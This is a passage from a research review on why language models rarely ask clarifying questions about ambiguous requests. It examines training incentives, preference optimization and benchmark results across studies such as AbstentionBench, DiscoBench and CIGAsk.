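The decision rule explains why the first two examples differ. One Rochester is much more likely to be the one meant, and a user who meant the other loses only a few seconds. None of the three Giants teams is much more likely than the others, and answering for all three would take three long lists of players. In the JavaScript example, the reply may go straight into a program, where a question would cause an error and no person would see it.

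OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a new version of the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The notes list changes on false premises, teenage users and the limits of a model's abilities, plus some small edits. They do not mention asking, so the guideline on asking is probably much the same, though a small edit could have affected it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to "strict rules and decision procedures". With ambiguous requests, that approach would leave Claude to judge in each case whether to ask for clarification or make an assumption.

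These documents describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. They can't show what caused the low ask rates on AmbigQA, and the October 2025 version of the Model Spec is newer than any OpenAI model in Su and Cardie's main results. But they give a reason to expect low ask rates even when a developer has thought about ambiguity. If training does discourage questions like the one about Rochester, that is what OpenAI wants. A silent guess about the Giants would be a clearer sign of a problem.

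By that standard, a good reply to "Who played Annie?" names Aileen Quinn, specifies the 1982 film, and perhaps adds the actresses from the 1999 and 2014 versions. A model that replied this way to every such question would have an ask rate of zero.

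## Whether training discourages asking

Even if developers want their models to ask few questions, the argument from incentives still depends on its fourth premise, that rewards for answering made models ask less. If that premise is true, models should ask about ambiguous requests less often after preference optimization or reinforcement learning, when the rewards are introduced, than at earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). If training never taught asking, the base model, which has only been through pretraining, and all later checkpoints should rarely ask. Supervised fine-tuning could also reduce asking without any rewards, because its example replies almost always answer the request.

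Base models are awkward to test because they continue a text instead of replying to a user. Given "Who played Annie?", a base model may write another trivia question, as if continuing a quiz. Researchers can give it a dialogue to continue, but how often it asks for clarification then depends partly on the kind of dialogue.

### How scoring one reply favors a guess

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that preference optimization might discourage asking because raters usually judge only the next reply and can't see what a clarifying question would lead to.

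Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater sees one reply to an ambiguous request and has one reading in mind. A guess matches that reading 70% of the time, and scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.7. A clarifying question scores 0.4 because it is relevant but contains no answer. If the rater could reply to the question and see the answer, the full exchange would score 0.9. Asking would therefore serve users better by 0.2, but a model rated on single replies would score 0.3 higher on average by guessing, even if it recognized the ambiguity perfectly.

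With these numbers, raters who score single replies prefer a guess when the most likely reading has a probability above 40%, but users would be better off with a question unless that probability is above 90%. Since the raters prefer a question below 40%, a model trained this way should still ask when it has no good guess, as the Minecraft builders did about the color of a block.

Many raters choose between two replies instead of scoring each one. A rater would then prefer the guess in the 70% of cases where it matches what the user meant and the question in the other 30%, whether the question alone deserves 0.4 or 0.8. A standard reward model would learn to score the guess higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, on its own scale.

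How much this changes the model depends on where it starts. Preference optimization usually penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point. In the standard formulation, the best possible result of training satisfies

odds of asking after = odds of asking before × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the question's score minus the guess's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. With the single-reply scores above, Δ is −0.3. If β is 0.1, a model that asked about 20% of such requests ends up asking about 1.2%. If raters scored the full exchange instead, Δ would be +0.2 and the same model would end up asking about 65%. But a model that started at 0.1% would reach only about 0.7%, even with the better scores. Rewards have little effect on a reply that the model hardly ever gives, so a lack of examples in supervised fine-tuning could keep the ask rate low whatever the raters prefer.

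The mechanism lowers the scores of questions, but not of every reply that acknowledges ambiguity. A reply that names the actress in each version of *Annie* contains the right answer whichever version a rater has in mind, so it could score higher than a guess. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity, but this would require a further reason for raters to prefer a guess that doesn't mention the ambiguity to an answer for each reading.

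### Clarifications in emotional-support chats

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 100 conversations in which one crowd worker gave another emotional support, and at each of the supporter's turns they had a model write the next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 labeled each message as a clarification (checking what the other person meant), a follow-up question (asking for more about something already understood), an acknowledgment such as "I see", or none of these.

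They trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO, saving ten checkpoints from each stage. They also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback with DPO or PPO. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa times 100, which measures how often a model and the human supporter clarified at the same points. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 100 means perfect agreement.

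| Source of the messages | Clarifications (%) | Agreement on clarifications | Follow-up questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05 | 48.5 | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 12.4 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 0.93 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Llama 7B, base | 3.01 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2.24 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 2.11 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
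| Llama 7B, then PPO | 2.58 | 6.5 | 12.1 |

The best-known result is a correlation of −0.78 in Mistral between the amount of DPO training and agreement on clarification. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such correlation. The result does not show that models clarify less often with more DPO training. The final DPO model clarified about twice as often as the model before it, though both rates were below 1%.

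Even the fall in agreement is uncertain. The table's percentages fit a total of about 860 messages per model, so Mistral wrote about four clarifications before DPO and eight after. Shaikh and colleagues also started DPO from the one of ten fine-tuned checkpoints that agreed best with people. Its score was probably partly luck on these conversations, so some decline would be likely even if DPO had no effect. The DPO checkpoints also come from a single run, so neighboring ones share most of their training, and the correlation is weaker evidence than ten separate models would provide.

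The Llama results don't show a clear drop in clarifications either. By the same estimate, the base model wrote about 26, the fine-tuned model 19, the DPO model 18 and the PPO model 22. The largest drop was between the base and fine-tuned models, before any preference optimization. Shaikh and colleagues report that the three labeled acts became 7% less common on average after PPO, but one of the three, clarifications, became 15% more common.

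Follow-up questions are better evidence for the incentive claim. They fell by 20% to 26% after preference optimization in all three comparisons, and they were common enough for the drop to be meaningful. Preference optimization seems to have made these models ask fewer questions in supportive conversations. But many follow-up questions keep a conversation going without clarifying what a request means. For example, when someone said that friends were upset about a planned move to a new job, the human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the job.

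The base model clarified about as often as people did. Pretraining evidently can produce clarifications when the text looks like a conversation between people, which counts against the idea that models never had the habit of clarifying. But the model's low agreement with people suggests that it seldom clarified where a person would have.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of chat logs, reports that AI assistants seldom start a clarification. But in a set of human dialogues that the study used for comparison, the people in the assistant's role also clarified only about 2% of the time. An ask rate of 2% across all requests therefore isn't by itself a sign that training suppresses asking.

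### What raters and model judges prefer

If rewards discourage questions, preferred replies should contain questions less often than rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference data they had used for DPO, for replies with questions of any kind. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

This fits the proposed mechanism, but the count doesn't separate ambiguous requests from clear ones. A question about a clear request wastes the user's time, so raters should mark it down. The count also includes questions that clarify nothing, such as offers of further help. A better test would compare the two kinds of reply on ambiguous requests only.

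In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two human preference datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of replies. The raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of those disagreements, an underspecified prompt was a cause in 20% and 22% of cases, respectively. For instance, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. This could reasonably mean describing the server's qualities, as one reply did, or displaying a command prompt and waiting for input, as the other did.

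Standard training pipelines often keep only the reply that most raters chose. Reward models trained this way scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, and training on every rater's label didn't fix this. Such a reward model would train a chat model to answer the more popular reading, as in the 70/30 example.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also looked at model judges, which developers use to compare chat models. On a set of underspecified prompts, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The judge scored only one reply, so the score couldn't reflect a better answer later in the conversation.

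The lower score may not reflect a bias, since covering both readings can be better than asking when the answers are short. The argument from incentives needs a comparison between asking and silently guessing, which these two averages don't include. A second test does include one, but only for six prompts. Among the 50 prompts from the WildBench benchmark that seemed most likely to divide raters, these were the six where one model asked for clarification instead of answering directly. The judge preferred the other model's reply in five of them.

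### Preferences after the user has replied

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed when a reply is scored. They took questions with several annotated answers from AmbigQA and Natural Questions, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. When a model asked a clarifying question, a simulated user replied and the model then answered. The clarifying question was scored by the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer was scored the same way, and it won any tie.

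In the first experiment, the models always asked, and DPO taught them to ask better questions. One version ranked candidate questions by an ordinary reward model's scores, and another ranked them by the results of the finished exchanges. The second version scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher on F1, which measures how well the final answers matched what the users wanted. Judging a question by what it leads to therefore helps a model choose a useful one. But the reward model only ranked questions against each other, so the comparison doesn't show whether its scores would make a model ask less.

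In a second experiment, the models could ask or answer, and DPO with the new scores made them ask more often. Llama 2 7B went from asking about 12% of questions to 56%, Llama 3 8B from 40% to 57%, and Gemma 7B from 43% to 61%. Preference optimization can therefore make models ask more when the score rewards the results of asking. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary scores make models ask less, because the researchers didn't train the same models on single-reply scores.

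The models learned to ask more often but learned little about which questions were ambiguous. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer matched AmbigQA's labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. A separate classifier reached 59.0%. Matching the labels wasn't the goal, though, because asking about an ambiguous question doesn't help if the model can't answer either reading. Llama 2 was better at choosing when to answer directly. Its direct-answer accuracy, which required the question to be clear and the answer correct, was 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choice.

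The simulated users probably made asking look more useful than it is, because they knew the answer they wanted and real users typically don't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. On questions with only one annotated answer, Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it always asked. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find the answer even when the request is clear, but hints in the replies could produce the same gain.

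### Rewards for answers that a program can check

A program that checks final answers gives both a clarifying question and "I don't know" a score of 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how such a reward affects refusals. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The researchers tested the models on unanswerable questions before and after training.

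Refusals fell in every model. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares the two kinds of training. SUM is the researchers' own set of unanswerable problems, and MATH-500 is a set of ordinary ones.

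| Model | UMWP refused, standard → mixed (%) | SUM refused, standard → mixed (%) | MATH-500 accuracy, standard → mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 70 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 72 → 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 70 → 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 43 → 40 |

This experiment is the best evidence that a reward can suppress replies other than answers. It compares each model with itself, and the mixed training shows that reinforcement learning lowers refusals only when refusing is never rewarded. Standard training contained no unanswerable problems, so a model lost no reward by always guessing.

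Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed with the 10% mixture, but its average refusal rate on the unanswerable sets rose to about 90% when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. We would expect this if the model almost never refused at first and so had few chances to earn the reward for refusing. The other models may have learned faster because they already refused more often, though they were also larger.

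The experiment measures refusals, and a model could write "I don't know" less often without becoming any less likely to ask for a missing number. Also, only some SUM problems are underspecified. In these, the researchers deleted a key fact or made it vague, for example by replacing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" with "the set of some positive integers". Other problems have impossible conditions, refer to things that don't exist in the problem, or have no question at all. The results don't separate these kinds, so they can't show how much refusals fell on underspecified problems alone.

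The results also don't show whether the models recognized that the problems they stopped refusing were unsolvable. A drop from 30% to 8% could come from a higher threshold for refusing, which would reduce refusals of both solvable and unsolvable problems. Shi and colleagues argue that the mixed training taught the models to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Part of their evidence is that refusals also rose on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of those questions, but all of them were unanswerable, so the model could have scored 99% by refusing nearly every question that wasn't about math.

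*Abstain-R1* (2026) also shows that rewards can move this threshold. It trains a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model handled unanswerable ones best but also declined many more that it could have answered.

### Reasoning models and missing context

*AbstentionBench* studies reasoning training more broadly, using 20 sets of questions. It counts a reply as abstaining if it asks for clarification, admits uncertainty, points out a problem, or covers several readings. Abstention recall is how often a model abstains on the questions where it should.

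DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had a recall of 0.46, compared with 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. For s1.1 32B and its starting model, Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 0.43 and 0.71. The paper describes this as an average drop of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Relative to the starting models, recall fell by 30% and 39%.

Some of the questions are obviously underspecified requests. The researchers made them by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems, so a model might be asked for a total without being given any amounts. Recall fell on these too. A lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for the drop, since the starting models noticed missing information more often.

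But rewards may not have caused the drop, because both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. If those examples always end in an answer, imitation alone could teach a model to invent the missing amounts. OpenAI's o1, which did learn to reason through reinforcement learning, abstained on about 95% of the grade-school math problems when their context was removed. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to explain why, but a model can evidently go through reinforcement learning and still abstain when information is missing.

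The reasoning models often expressed doubt before giving a confident answer. When the judge also read their reasoning, recall rose, but so did the number of responses to answerable questions that it counted as abstentions. Some of the doubt therefore came from routine checking rather than from recognizing that a fact was missing.

Other models show no such decline. In the Minecraft conversations that Madge and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1 8B produced 354 questions and the older Llama 2 13B produced 276. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no separate reasoning training, produced the most, at 383. These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, and the prompt required questions about unclear instructions, so the counts are weak evidence about either version of the incentive claim.

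### The same model at every stage

Another part of *AbstentionBench* comes closest to a full before-and-after test. It tests the Tülu 3 models, which start from Llama 3.1 base models and whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 |
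| DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.51 | 0.66 |

DPO raised recall by 0.10 in both sizes, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of the incentive claim. Reinforcement learning lowered recall by 0.01 to 0.02, but the judge model was right only about 88% of the time, so such a small change is weak evidence of a real effect.

The contrast with Shi and colleagues may arise partly because their prompts invited the models to write "I don't know" during training. The models could then learn that this reply never earned a reward. If a model rarely declines during training, the reward has little to discourage.

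For questions whose context lacks a needed detail, such as a math problem without its numbers, the 8B model's recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, unlike the average. The researchers suspect that the example data contained few questions of this kind. This looks like the case in which a model learns to answer from example replies, not from rewards. The researchers report no such drop for questions whose intent is unclear, which are closer to the Annie question. One example is "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which doesn't say which team "we" are.

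The gains could also have come from the Tülu training data, which included examples from CoCoNot, the source of some of the test questions. And because the benchmark counts several kinds of reply together, the ask rate could have fallen while recall rose. DPO might have taught the models to cover several readings instead of asking which one the user meant, as we would expect given that model judges scored such replies higher.

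*Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of factual writing, tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and also found that the DPO model refused more often than the fine-tuned one and made more claims that its sources supported. Raters evidently don't always favor an answer over a refusal. But refusing to write about an unfamiliar subject isn't the same as asking a clarifying question, and the user's request may have been clear.

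*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests a related gap, between judging whether an answer is acceptable and listing all the acceptable answers. The base model had this gap before any training that might have rewarded short, decisive replies. It listed 74% more answers than there were correct ones, without being more accurate, so it wasn't stopping early. The instruction-tuned model had the smallest gap when it used its own chat format. If ambiguity works the same way, models may fail to mention a second reading because producing it is harder than recognizing it, even before training rewards any kind of reply.

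### The missing control

None of these studies measures both explicit verdicts and ask rates on the same requests at every stage of training. Shaikh and colleagues measured clarifications, and the Tülu comparison measured the broader category of abstention, but neither collected verdicts. Du and Hu compared base and tuned models' hidden states but not their ask rates. Su and Cardie measured verdicts and asking, but only in finished models.

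Both measures are necessary because a falling ask rate can have more than one cause. If the verdicts also get worse, the model may have lost some of its ability to recognize ambiguity. If they stay as good, the model has become less willing to act on what it recognizes. The table shows the results expected for ambiguous requests under each explanation.

| Explanation | Verdicts across stages | Ask rate of base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After rewards |
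|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards lowered asking | Stay accurate | Substantial | Substantial | Falls |
| Example replies lowered asking | Stay accurate | Substantial | Falls | Stays low |
| Training never taught asking | Stay accurate | Low | Low | Low |
| Models can't recognize the ambiguity | Near chance | Similar to clear requests | Similar to clear requests | Similar to clear requests |

The test would need clear requests at every stage too. If asking fell equally on both kinds, training might only have removed pointless questions.

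The models for such a test already exist. Laubrock lists public checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B. One branch of OLMo 3 goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. Testing it would help separate the effect of rewards from that of example replies.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether models keep track of information in their prompts, using both their output and a probe on their hidden states. In OLMo 2 7B, the accuracy of both improved mainly during supervised fine-tuning. But over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, an OLMo 3 model's accuracy at recalling the information fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. If asking fell in a similar way while verdicts held steady, the incentive claim would have much better support.

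The same paper warns that comparing training stages doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the data change too. A stricter experiment would start from one fine-tuned checkpoint and train two copies on the same requests and candidate replies. One copy would be trained on preferences between single replies, and the other on preferences based on the finished exchanges those replies lead to, as in Zhang, Knox and Choi's work. If the first copy asked less than the starting checkpoint and the second asked more, while both judged equally well which requests were ambiguous, the ranking method would explain the difference in asking.

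Low ask rates make such changes hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 ambiguous requests at each stage. They could instead give every checkpoint the same two replies, a clarifying question and a direct answer, and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. This would also work for base models, and it could show the clarifying question becoming less probable even in a model that never asks.

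## What prompting and training models to ask reveals

If a hint or a little training makes a model ask at the right moments, it may have already been able to recognize ambiguous requests and only now begun to act on that ability. Qwen's improvement after self-distillation on faulty questions suggests this, because the model learned from its own outputs. But a model that asks more may instead be asking more about all requests, including clear ones, or it may have newly learned to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones.

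The invented figures below show how to tell these apart. Each pair gives the rate for ambiguous requests, then the rate for clear ones.

| What changed | Called ambiguous before training (%) | Asked about before (%) | Asked about after (%) | d' of asking, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks more everywhere | 60 / 38 | 10 / 3 | 50 / 27 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| Asks more selectively | 80 / 20 | 10 / 3 | 80 / 20 | 0.6 → 1.7 |
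| Learned a new distinction | 60 / 38 | 10 / 3 | 80 / 20 | 0.6 → 1.7 |

In the top row, balanced accuracy rises from 53.5% to 61.5% only because the model lowered its threshold for asking; its sensitivity (d') stays the same. The other two rows have identical ask rates and differ only in the verdicts the model gave before training. Training elicited an existing ability if those verdicts were already as good as the model's later asking, and probably taught a new one if they were much worse.

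Poor verdicts are weaker evidence than good ones, since a better prompt might have improved them. It also matters whether the model was given a hint without examples or thousands of labeled examples, because only the labeled examples can teach it which requests are ambiguous.

### A hint to search agents

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave such a hint to agents that answer questions by searching the web in several steps. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points where a vague or wrong description should make the agent ask. One question mentions a game by a certain studio that "won an award". Two of the studio's games fit, and an agent that picks the wrong one keeps researching that game. About a quarter of the points are false premises rather than ambiguities, such as a made-up nickname for the Netherlands. If the agent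 asks about the right thing, a simulated user supplies the missing clue.

Each agent worked once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that warned of possible ambiguity and told it to ask when necessary. The table gives averages for the ten models with valid results in both conditions.

| Measure | Neutral prompt | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Detection F1 (%) | 45.3 | 64.9 |
| Questions per task | 0.55 | 1.05 |
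| Share of questions on target (%) | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| Tasks answered correctly (%) | 28.6 | 33.7 |

Detection F1 measures how well an agent chooses when to ask. It combines the share of ambiguous points where the agent asked the right question with how rarely it asked at clear ones. An agent that notices two candidates and guesses is scored as having missed the ambiguity. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that the hint mostly helped models "spot ambiguity", but the agents may have noticed just as much without the hint and asked less often.

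The number of questions nearly doubled, yet about nine in ten were still on target, which is good evidence that the agents could already tell many of the ambiguous points from the clear ones. Qwen3.6-Max almost never asked with the neutral prompt, and 51.5% of its decisions were still correct on the benchmark, so roughly half of the points it reached were clear. Extra questions placed at random would have been on target only about half the time.

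The hint, like Aggarwal's instruction to judge predictability first, may have created the recognition instead of revealing it. More reasoning had a similar effect without any hint. When Tao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high, it asked correctly at 47.3% of ambiguous points, up from 37.2%. The agents also nearly always searched before asking, and an ambiguity is easier to see in search results that list several candidates than in the question "Who played Annie?"

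The hint increased how often the agents asked questions much more than it improved their final answers. Tasks have an average of 2.2 points that call for a question, but even with the hint the agents asked only about one question per task. Five of the models also answered versions of the questions with the ambiguity removed. They got 63.0% of those right on average, compared with 30.3% of the ambiguous versions without the hint and 36.3% with it. The hint recovered less than a fifth of the accuracy lost to ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as often with the hint, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

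Tao and colleagues also found that agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of ambiguous points. Agents that guessed after at most three searches got past 56.5%, and those that guessed after more searches got past 51.9%. The researchers suspect that the agents that searched longer knew of several candidates but didn't ask about them. Those points may also just have been harder. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the agents chose when to search and when to ask.

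### Training that lowers the threshold

Training can make a model ask more often without making it much better at telling which requests need a question. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, PIR, to ask the user questions while it reasons. They took written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, found the steps where the next words were least certain, and had GPT-4o-mini insert a clarifying question and a reply at those steps. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a simulated user on mathematics, coding and document editing.

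They then tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, each labeled ambiguous or clear. The model had to either ask a clarifying question or answer. *CollabLLM* (2025), which trains a model to collaborate with users over several turns, reports the same test. The table adds d' values calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Asked, ambiguous (%) | Asked, clear (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d' |
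|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.4 | 55.5 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 9.6 | 53.3 | 0.32 |
| PIR | 49.5 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 0.53 |
| *CollabLLM* | 52.8 | 27.7 | 62.6 | 0.66 |

PIR's advantage over GPT-4o comes from asking more readily, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it learned to identify when clarification is needed. PIR asked for clarification on about three times as many ambiguous questions as GPT-4o, but also on nearly seven times as many clear ones. Its d', a measure of how well it distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones, is no higher than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o had lowered its threshold for asking to PIR's and changed nothing else, its balanced accuracy would have been about 63%.

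That advantage also depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If one question in five were ambiguous, GPT-4o would choose correctly about 80% of the time and PIR about 66%.

The reward helps explain the shift. A correct direct answer receives a base score, while a correct answer after one helpful question can score twice as much. A useless question doesn't change the score. The simulated user's opening requests were also ambiguous by design, so the model had little reason to learn when not to ask.

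Chen and colleagues trained a different model from GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show exactly what their training changed. *CollabLLM* comes closer to a before-and-after comparison because its model builds on Llama 3.1 8B. The rise in d' from 0.32 to 0.66 suggests that training improved sensitivity. Lowering Llama's threshold for asking to the trained model's level would have raised its balanced accuracy from 53.3% to only about 56%, compared with the trained model's 62.6%. But a d' of 0.66 is still low, about the same as that of the best verdicts on AmbigQA without retrieved passages.

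Training can also make the threshold for asking adjustable. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) stated in the prompt the penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the answer. The model could answer one reading, answer several, or ask. Models that were only prompted failed to adapt to the penalties, even when they reasoned about them first.

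Berant and colleagues then had Gemma 2 9B hold many conversations about each question and fine-tuned it on the ones with the highest scores after penalties. The trained model adapted its behavior to the size of the penalties, including sizes it had not seen in training. It had written all the assistant replies in its training data, so it could already produce the necessary kinds of reply and mainly learned when to use each one.

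### A perfect score with a simple rule

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports the largest improvement, using a game built from shopping dialogues. A customer says something like "What size is that jacket?" and the model has to work out which object the customer means, given the dialogue and a list of candidate objects with details such as brand and price.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that didn't need one and did not ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. After supervised fine-tuning, it made the right decision in all 2,483 test episodes.

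The earlier figures overstate how confused the untrained model was. Its prompt described it as a shopping assistant but did not mention that it had to identify an object. The researchers counted any reply that ended in a question mark as a question, and most of these replies offered to add something to the cart or to help with something else. Only a handful asked which object the customer meant, so the 51.9% is not a false-alarm rate for clarifying questions.

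The perfect score is also easier to achieve than it sounds because, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, a model can tell from the list whether to ask. The list contained only the object the customer meant in every clear episode and several objects in every ambiguous one. A model could decide correctly by asking whenever the list had more than one entry, without reading what the customer said.

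The model's F1 score for deciding whether to ask reached 0.973 after only 150 training episodes, and such fast learning fits such a simple rule. Choosing good questions took far more data. In episodes that needed at least two questions, the model found the right object 33% of the time after 150 episodes, 71% after about 11,000 and 88% after about 30,000.

In another version, the researchers froze the fine-tuned model and trained a small component to choose between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer. More than 99% of the component's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remained.

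To test whether the model already had this ability, the researchers also tried a prompt that makes a model analyze the ambiguity before it replies. *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (2023) had reported that ChatGPT began to ask useful questions on Abg-CoQA with such a prompt, though it remained far behind fine-tuned models on questions about finance. In the shopping game, the prompt made Qwen ask in 83.5% of the ambiguous episodes but also in 78.6% of the clear ones, so it mostly made Qwen ask more often whether or not the episode was ambiguous.

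Fine-tuning therefore taught Qwen a new distinction, according to the test in the table of invented figures. But a 7-billion-parameter model can surely tell a list of one object from a list of five. Before fine-tuning, it probably didn't know that the list contained exactly the objects the customer could mean, which a person new to the game would also have to learn.

The result shows how quickly a model can learn which cue matters in a narrow task, but not whether the model could recognize ambiguity in ordinary requests. A harder version would list several objects in the clear episodes too and have the customer identify one by price or brand, so that the model would have to compare the request with the list.

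### Rewarding the decision and the question separately

A reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish between failing to ask and asking the wrong question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewarded the decision to ask and the question itself separately. They used their method, CIGAsk, to train Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, 16% of them ambiguous. For example, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" is ambiguous if the table covers both 2018 and 2019.

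The model always received a reward for a correct final answer. A second reward depended on whether it asked for clarification. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and lost 0.3 for asking about a clear question or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. It received no bonus for answering a clear question directly.

A third reward concerned the content of the question. A frozen copy of the model estimated how likely the correct answer was with and without the user's reply:

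gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A vague clarifying question has a gain close to zero because the reply adds little. A more specific question, such as "Which period are you asking about?", gets the year, which makes the correct answer much more likely.

The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues removed one or both of these rewards. Answer quality is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one (F1, as a percentage) on the questions where it asked. The d' values are calculated from the ask rates.

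| Rewards besides the final answer | Asked, ambiguous (%) | Asked, clear (%) | d' | Answer quality after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and content | 87.3 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 76.8 |
| Content only | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 73.3 |
| Decision only | 76.3 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 70.0 |
| Neither | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 65.7 |

Rewarding the decision whether to ask lowered the model's threshold for asking and also made it better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The model trained with both rewards asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. With the content-only model's sensitivity, asking on 87% of the ambiguous questions would have meant asking on roughly 61% of the clear ones.

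The content reward hardly affected sensitivity, but it made the questions more useful. Its effect was larger in a 3-billion-parameter version. Without the reward, that model asked about as often, but the quality of its answers after asking fell to nearly zero. A developer who rewarded only the decision whether to ask could therefore get a small model that asks at reasonable times but learns little from the replies.

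Training seems to have taught Qwen to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones more than it brought out an ability Qwen already had. Before training, when a prompt let it choose between asking and answering, Qwen asked about 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones. Training then rewarded the correct decision on thousands of examples. Some of what it learned may apply only to financial tables, where the missing detail is often the year or the period. Each version comes from a single training run, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

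Even with the full method, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary, because it asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions and only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. The same method worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones. How selective a model becomes evidently depends on the model as well as the reward.

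### Asking in new domains

If a model trained on one subject also asks selectively about very different requests, the training has probably brought out a general ability, whereas a model that is selective only within that subject has probably learned a narrow rule.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) reports the clearest test of such transfer. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 3,509 conversations, some with retrieved documents, to ask a clarifying question or mark the user's last question as clear. In one conversation, the assistant recommends two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card".

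The dataset also contains clear questions that look ambiguous. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has just mentioned working in the Northeast division. To make these questions, the researchers had a language model write questions meant to be ambiguous, then kept the ones that people judged clear.

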